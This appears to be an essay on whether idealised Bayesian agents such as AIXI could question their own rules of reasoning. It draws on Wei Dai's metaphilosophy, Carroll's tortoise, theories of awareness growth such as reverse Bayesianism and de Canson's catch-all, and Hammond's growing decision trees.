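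Pascal and Fermat valued a gamble at its average winnings, but this rule had a fault too. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays you £2 if the first head comes on the first toss, £4 if it comes on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds £1 to the average, so the average is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay even £50 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging utilities instead of sums of money. If doubling your money always adds the same amount of utility, the game is worth only £4 to someone who owns nothing else. Two centuries later, Allais criticised expected utility as well.

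The statistics student had a teacher who already knew the right method. Tartaglia had to find fault with the best method anyone knew.

### Wei Dai's argument

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, argues that an ideal agent could not do what Tartaglia did. He has in mind an agent like AIXI, whose prior over computer programs he calls the *universal prior*. His argument runs as follows:

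1. People have found that Bayesian updating from a universal prior, combined with maximising expected utility, is probably wrong or at least incomplete.
2. An agent built to follow these rules could never find this out.
3. People therefore have an ability that such an agent lacks, however intelligent it is in other ways.

Dai calls this ability philosophical. The first premise is the most open to dispute, and he presents it as an assumption with the words "Assuming that they are indeed wrong". If the rules are correct, people who doubt them are making a mistake that the agent avoids.

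One complaint about the universal prior is that it rules out anything no computer can do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If explorers found a box that answered such questions and was right whenever anyone could check, a person might come to believe that it did something no computer could. The agent gives that explanation a probability of zero, because all its hypotheses are programs, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero.

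The agent will never believe the truth about the box, but it can still predict nearly all of the box's answers. Suppose the explorers ask about a million programs in order. A separate program with the number that stop written into it could work out which ones do, by running them all until that many had stopped. The number takes only about 20 bits to write down, so a fairly short program can reproduce all million answers, and the agent has that program among its hypotheses. If the agent always predicts the answer it thinks more likely, it will make at most as many mistakes as the program has bits, which might be a few hundred.

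The complaint about updating is harder to assess. Suppose a machine that can predict your choices tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the machine pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Someone who would pay gains $4,950 a game on average. An agent that has updated on tails expects only to lose $100 by paying, so it refuses and averages nothing. Some philosophers think the agent should pay, and others think refusing is right once the coin has landed.

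This case also casts doubt on the second premise. If the agent hears about the game before the toss and can bind itself to pay, doing so maximises its expected utility. An agent that can think about its own future behaviour may therefore conclude, using its own rules, that it would do better to break one of them later. AIXI can't reach this conclusion because it has no hypotheses about itself. The calculation also doesn't help an agent that first hears about the game after the coin has landed tails.

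Even if both premises hold, it's puzzling that people have this ability. Dai points out that evolution couldn't have foreseen a need for it, and it's hard to see how it helped foragers or early farmers. He suggests three explanations: almost every kind of mind can do philosophy, and expected utility maximisers are a rare exception; evolution produced the ability as a side effect of something else; or people were lucky. He didn't know how to tell which was right. The second is at least easy to imagine, since a forager benefits from noticing that a sign she has always trusted, such as a kind of track, has become unreliable.

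Dai also asks whether the faults people find in these rules are faults for everyone. We are inclined to call an expected utility maximiser defective if it can't see that its prior is wrong. But if it didn't share our moral views, many people would conclude that morality depends on human nature. Dai suspects that rationality depends less on the details of human minds than morality does, but he admits he can't show it.

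### Can a Bayesian agent be confused?

Dai returned to the subject in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), observing that people sometimes notice that a situation is unlike anything they have learned from, and feel confused instead of confidently applying their old habits. A reader replied that a Bayesian agent with a wide enough prior would do something similar. If a coin landed heads 1,000 times and then tails, the agent would become less certain and might bet differently until it had learned more.

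We can check this with a simple prior. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of one half that the coin always lands heads, and spreads the other half evenly over every possible bias. After 1,000 heads, it thinks the chance of tails on the next toss is about one in a million. A single tail rules out the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads, and the chance of another tail rises to about one in 500. An agent that had been betting heavily on heads would now have good reason to stop and investigate.

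The agent is unsure only about the coin, though this can look a lot like confusion. Tartaglia was unsure which rule for dividing stakes was fair, and watching more games wouldn't have told him. A Bayesian agent could learn to predict which rule gamblers will eventually accept. AIXI could even write a persuasive essay against the universal prior if it were rewarded for doing so, but it would still use that prior to choose every word.

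Perhaps people are no better off. A reader of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, and that people just produce opinions that depend on their priors and environment. Dai answered that he had considered this possibility and wished more people would study it.

Human criticism could depend on fixed rules and still be useful. A computer's processor always carries out the same kinds of instruction, but it can switch to a better chess program. Likewise, a brain might work by fixed rules at one level and have replaceable methods of reasoning at another. AIXI has difficulty because the rules it would need to question are the fixed ones. A logical inductor can replace its traders but not its way of setting prices. People may also have fixed rules at the lowest level whose faults they can't detect, and finding faults in probability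 theory doesn't rule this out.

### Carroll's tortoise

An agent can only examine its rules of reasoning by using rules of reasoning. The logician and novelist Lewis Carroll illustrated this in 1895 with a conversation between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but it does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other.

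Achilles says that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise agrees, has him write this down as a third premise, and still doesn't accept the conclusion. So Achilles asks it to grant that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise grants this too, and Achilles adds it as a fourth premise. By the end of the story they have reached a thousand and one steps, and the tortoise still hasn't accepted the conclusion.

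More premises won't help the tortoise, because an agent can believe it ought to draw a conclusion and still not draw it, as with Broome's requirements of rationality. An agent without any rules would be stuck like the tortoise whenever it heard an argument, including an argument about which rules to adopt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, discussed the tortoise in 2008 and agreed that no argument can persuade a mind that cannot respond to arguments. He thinks people should examine their rules with the rules they have, since they have nothing else to use. This is circular, but a rule can still fail the examination. Suppose a woman always believes what most people believe. If she finds out that most people think doctors know more about medicine than the majority does, her own rule requires her to stop using it for medical questions.

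However, an agent that reasons by certain bad rules can examine them carefully and approve of them every time. Yudkowsky considers a mind that expects that anything that has happened often will stop happening. If someone points out that its method has always failed, it becomes more confident that the method will work next time.

People are partly protected from being stuck with the wrong rules because they have many rules and intuitions that can conflict. Tartaglia could test Pacioli's rule against his sense of what would be fair after a single round. AIXI has only one way of assessing anything, so it has nothing to check its assessments against. The theory of ideal agents always treats conflict as a defect, but conflict can help people discover that they started with the wrong rules.

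### Is philosophy a separate skill?

Dai thinks of philosophy as a slow method that may work on any kind of problem. Because it is so slow, people do best to use it to find faster methods, as they did when they developed science and logic. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he compares philosophy to a computer that may keep revising its answer without ever signalling that it has finished, like the limit-computable version of AIXI. A proof usually ends a dispute in mathematics, but perhaps no fixed number of objections and replies would end every dispute in philosophy.

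The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one. He thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and advances as they do, through small contributions from many people. Mathematicians don't do experiments either, and we don't usually suppose they need a special faculty for questioning things.

Several readers of *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* pointed out that questions tend to stop counting as philosophy once people know how to answer them. Physics and psychology both began as parts of philosophy, and much of logic moved into mathematics. How to divide the stakes in an abandoned game was still a matter of opinion in 1556, but it became a textbook exercise within a few centuries. If this is right, "philosophical" describes the state of a question more than the skill someone uses to answer it.

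In Dai's account of philosophical reasoning, people propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and what they have considered so far changes how they propose and evaluate the next ones. Scientists and mathematicians do all of this too. Tartaglia's objection was a counterexample of a kind any mathematician would recognise. If philosophical reasoning is a separate skill, there is also little sign that training improves it, since the wording and order of moral problems affected professional philosophers about as much as other academics.

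Dai's best evidence for a difference is that we understand what mathematicians and scientists do much better than we understand what philosophers do. But all three could be using one general ability that is easier to describe when someone can check the results.

### Thinking of a new possibility

Somebody has to think of a new idea before anyone can judge it. Decision theorists study a simple version of this called *awareness growth*, in which someone starts to consider a possibility that was not among their hypotheses before. An ideal agent never has to do this.

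The best-known theory of awareness growth comes from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that when people become aware of something new, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. If $P_0$ stands for a person's probabilities before the discovery and $P_1$ for those after it, then for any two old possibilities E and F,

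$$\frac{P_1(E)}{P_1(F)} = \frac{P_0(E)}{P_0(F)}$$

Suppose a woman is about to unwrap a book. She thinks there's a 0.6 probability that it's a novel and a 0.4 probability that it's poetry. Then she hears of short stories for the first time and gives them a probability of 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the other two, which she divides in the old ratio of three to two, so the novel gets 0.48 and poetry gets 0.32. If she later learns that the book isn't short stories, ordinary Bayesian updating returns her to 0.6 and 0.4, which explains the theory's name. The theory doesn't determine how much probability she should initially give short stories.

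Karni and Vierø define each possible state of the world by the result that each action would lead to. With two actions and two possible results, there are four states. Discovering a third result raises the number to nine. Columbus, for instance, could consider reaching India, turning back or sinking, but he could not consider finding a continent he had never heard of. Discovering a third action instead splits each of the original four states in two, making eight.

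People also discover connections they had ruled out. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the disease but gave zero probability to a link between them. Under Bayes' rule, a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. In Karni and Vierø's theory, it can rise, and the probabilities of all the other possibilities then fall by the same proportion.

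### When the old ratio seems wrong

*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) describes a case that seems to break the rule. A man looks at a restaurant without knowing that inspectors rate restaurants. When somebody tells him about the ratings, he realises that a restaurant with an A would have put it in the window. He sees no rating there, so he lowers his opinion of the kitchen.

Suppose he first thought the kitchen was 60% likely to be clean, and that 80% of clean kitchens and no dirty ones display an A. The probability that the kitchen is clean with no A in the window is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, and the probability that it is dirty with no A is 0.4. Seeing no A therefore lowers the chance that the kitchen is clean to 0.12/0.52, or about 23%.

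A defender of the rule can divide this into two steps. When the man hears about ratings, he splits the probability of "clean" into 0.48 with an A in the window and 0.12 without, leaving the old ratio unchanged. Then he updates on the empty window in the ordinary way. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a theory of such combined changes. The two-step account saves the rule but makes it harder to test, since we can explain almost any change in the ratio by saying that some old observation has become relevant.

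Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism because of similar cases. De Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, describes one in which a man expects a film to be in either French or German, then realizes it might be high-brow or low-brow. He already associates high-brow things more with France than with Germany. If he expects this cinema to show something low-brow, he will now think German more likely than before. The new distinction has connected two things he already believed, without anyone telling him anything new.

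The rule can also give two answers to one question. Before the woman with the book had heard of short stories, "it's a novel" and "it's prose" amounted to the same thing for her, and both had a probability of 0.6. If she keeps the ratio of novels to poetry, the probability of poetry drops to 0.32. If she keeps the ratio of prose to poetry instead, poetry stays at 0.4, and novels and short stories share the remaining 0.6. She needs a reason to prefer one description, and the rule doesn't provide one.

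Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction of the principle gives the right results. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew examined whether the standard arguments for Bayesian updating could produce a better rule, and found that arguments leading to the same conclusion about how to respond to evidence lead to different conclusions about awareness growth.

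### "Something else"

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks that ordinary Bayesian theory can handle all this. The woman with the book should never have been certain that it was a novel or poetry, because she had no evidence that ruled out everything else. She should have started with a third hypothesis, "something else", which philosophers call a *catch-all*. Suppose she gave it 0.2, novels 0.48 and poetry 0.32. When she hears of short stories, she only has to divide the 0.2, perhaps into 0.12 for short stories and 0.08 for whatever remains. On this account, she has learned to make a finer distinction, and her other probabilities don't need to change.

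Critics object that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a possibility she can't describe. De Canson replies that people often can. If the woman's friend loves experimental literature, the woman has good reason to think that the book is something unusual. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may reasonably expect the current ones to fail too, with no idea what will replace them. Someone who has never studied physics can describe supersymmetry only as "some other theory", but can still ask how likely it is. Karni and Vierø (2016) also extended their theory to people who expect to make discoveries they can't yet imagine.

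De Canson's account works well for the book, but it is less helpful with Pacioli's rule. A gambler in 1500 could have given some probability to "the right rule is one that nobody has thought of", but he could not have used it to divide 64 coins. De Canson also assumes an agent that reasons perfectly, and such an agent would have worked out Pascal and Fermat's answer immediately. The new possibilities in this theory are ways the world might be, whereas Tartaglia needed a new way to reason about a situation he fully understood.

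### Decision trees that grow

The economist Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, doesn't assume that anyone, even the theorist, has a complete list of possibilities. His agent draws as much as it can handle of a *decision tree*, a diagram of its choices and what might follow from them. Where it stops drawing, it estimates how well things would go from there, as a chess player judges a position without calculating to the end of the game. The agent makes the best choice according to this tree. Then it removes the branches that are no longer possible, adds any new ones it has become aware of, and chooses again.

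Hammond's main example is Odysseus, whose shortest way home passes the island of the Sirens. Suppose getting home early is worth 100, getting home late 90, and dying 0, and that hearing the Sirens and surviving adds 10. Each time the sorceress Kirke (Circe) tells him more about his situation, his best choice changes.

| What the sailor is aware of | His best choice | What he expects |
|---|---|---|
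| A short route past the island and a long way round | The short route | 100 |
| The Sirens' song, which has killed every sailor who heard it | The long way round | 90 |
| Wax, which blocks out the song | The short route, with wax in everyone's ears | 100 |
| Ropes, which can hold him to the mast | The short route, with wax for the crew and ropes for himself | 110 |

A sailor who knows only the first line maximises expected utility correctly, but he dies because his calculation leaves out the Sirens. Hammond thinks a sensible agent should allow for such gaps even before its first decision, for example by thinking more about the branches most likely to change the outcome.

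In this story, Kirke does the hardest part of the thinking. Hammond's theory describes how a decision tree can grow and how to choose once it has grown, but Odysseus learns about the new options, wax and ropes, from Kirke. His rule of choice stays the same throughout, and he never questions whether he should maximise expected utility.

### What would a definition of rationality have to include?

A definition of rationality that includes philosophical skill would have to let an agent replace some of the rules it reasons by, as people have done. It would also have to say what makes one agent better than another at thinking of new possibilities. Theories of awareness growth mostly start after the agent has become aware of a new possibility. For example, de Canson's reader does equally well whether she thinks of short stories herself or hears about them from a friend.

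The definition would also need a test of whether a new rule is better than the old one. The agent's own approval isn't enough, because even a mind that expects every pattern to reverse approves of its own reasoning. Results are sometimes a good test. If a thousand pairs of equally matched gamblers played on from 2–1, the leader would win about 750 of the games, which supports Pascal and Fermat's answer over Pacioli's. But results don't settle whether to pay the machine that tosses a coin. Paying does better on average over all tosses, but refusing does better once the coin has landed tails. Which comparison matters is another philosophical question.

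The definition also can't depend only on the rules an agent ends up with. Tartaglia never found the right way to divide the stakes, and nearly a century passed before anyone did. If rationality meant only having better rules, he would have been hardly more rational than someone who never noticed a problem with Pacioli's rule.
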